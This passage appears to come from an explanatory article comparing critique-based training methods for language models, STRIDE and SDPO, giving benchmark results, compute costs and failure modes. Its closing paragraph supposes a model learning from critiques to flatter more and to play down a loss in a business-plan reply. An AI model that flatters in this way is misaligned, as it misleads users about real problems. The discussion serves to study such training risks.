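Learning from revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But reading critiques was not enough by itself. A model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer, read the critique and try again got better at second attempts, but its first attempts at the logic puzzles were correct only 35% of the time.

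STRIDE uses critiques to decide where the model should try again. A second model comments on each step of a failed solution. The first model then restarts from the step with the first reported error, and from each earlier step, with the comments in its prompt. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy to 84.6%, compared with 74.6% for GRPO. A rival method that used a similarly accurate second model but converted the comments into a score for each step reached 81.4%.

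Restarting from several steps without any comments gave 79.1%, so both the restarts and the comments helped. STRIDE criticises scalar rewards, but its own updates depend only on a scalar reward for whether the final answer is correct. It uses language to find attempts worth rewarding.

### When the critique is wrong

Critiques can be wrong, especially early in training. An AI judge scored how well STRIDE's second model located errors, and the score rose from 0.08 out of 1 at first to 0.68 later. Zhang and colleagues argue that bad critiques do no harm, because if they make every new attempt fail, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This protection depends on an answer key, and none exists for whether a reply was honest enough. A judge that scores the revised reply may share the critic's mistake.

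SDPO has less protection, because its advantages come from the feedback rather than the reward. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that its updates are biased if the aim is to maximise expected reward. SDPO also depends on the model's ability to understand feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training eventually broke down when the teacher was always the latest version of the model, so the researchers made the teacher change more slowly.

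The compute needed for verbal feedback depends on its source. A program's error message takes almost none to produce, but Song and colleagues used a critic with 235 billion parameters to train a model with 8 billion. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, which a pass-or-fail reward would not have conveyed.

A critique can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a critic tells a model that its blunt reply about the business plan was discouraging. The model could add useful next steps, or it could play down the loss. SDPO would train it towards whichever change it associates with that complaint, so a model that already tends to flatter might learn to flatter more. If the critic mentions tone more often than accuracy, tone will probably also have more effect on training, but there is no explicit weight that a developer could inspect or correct.
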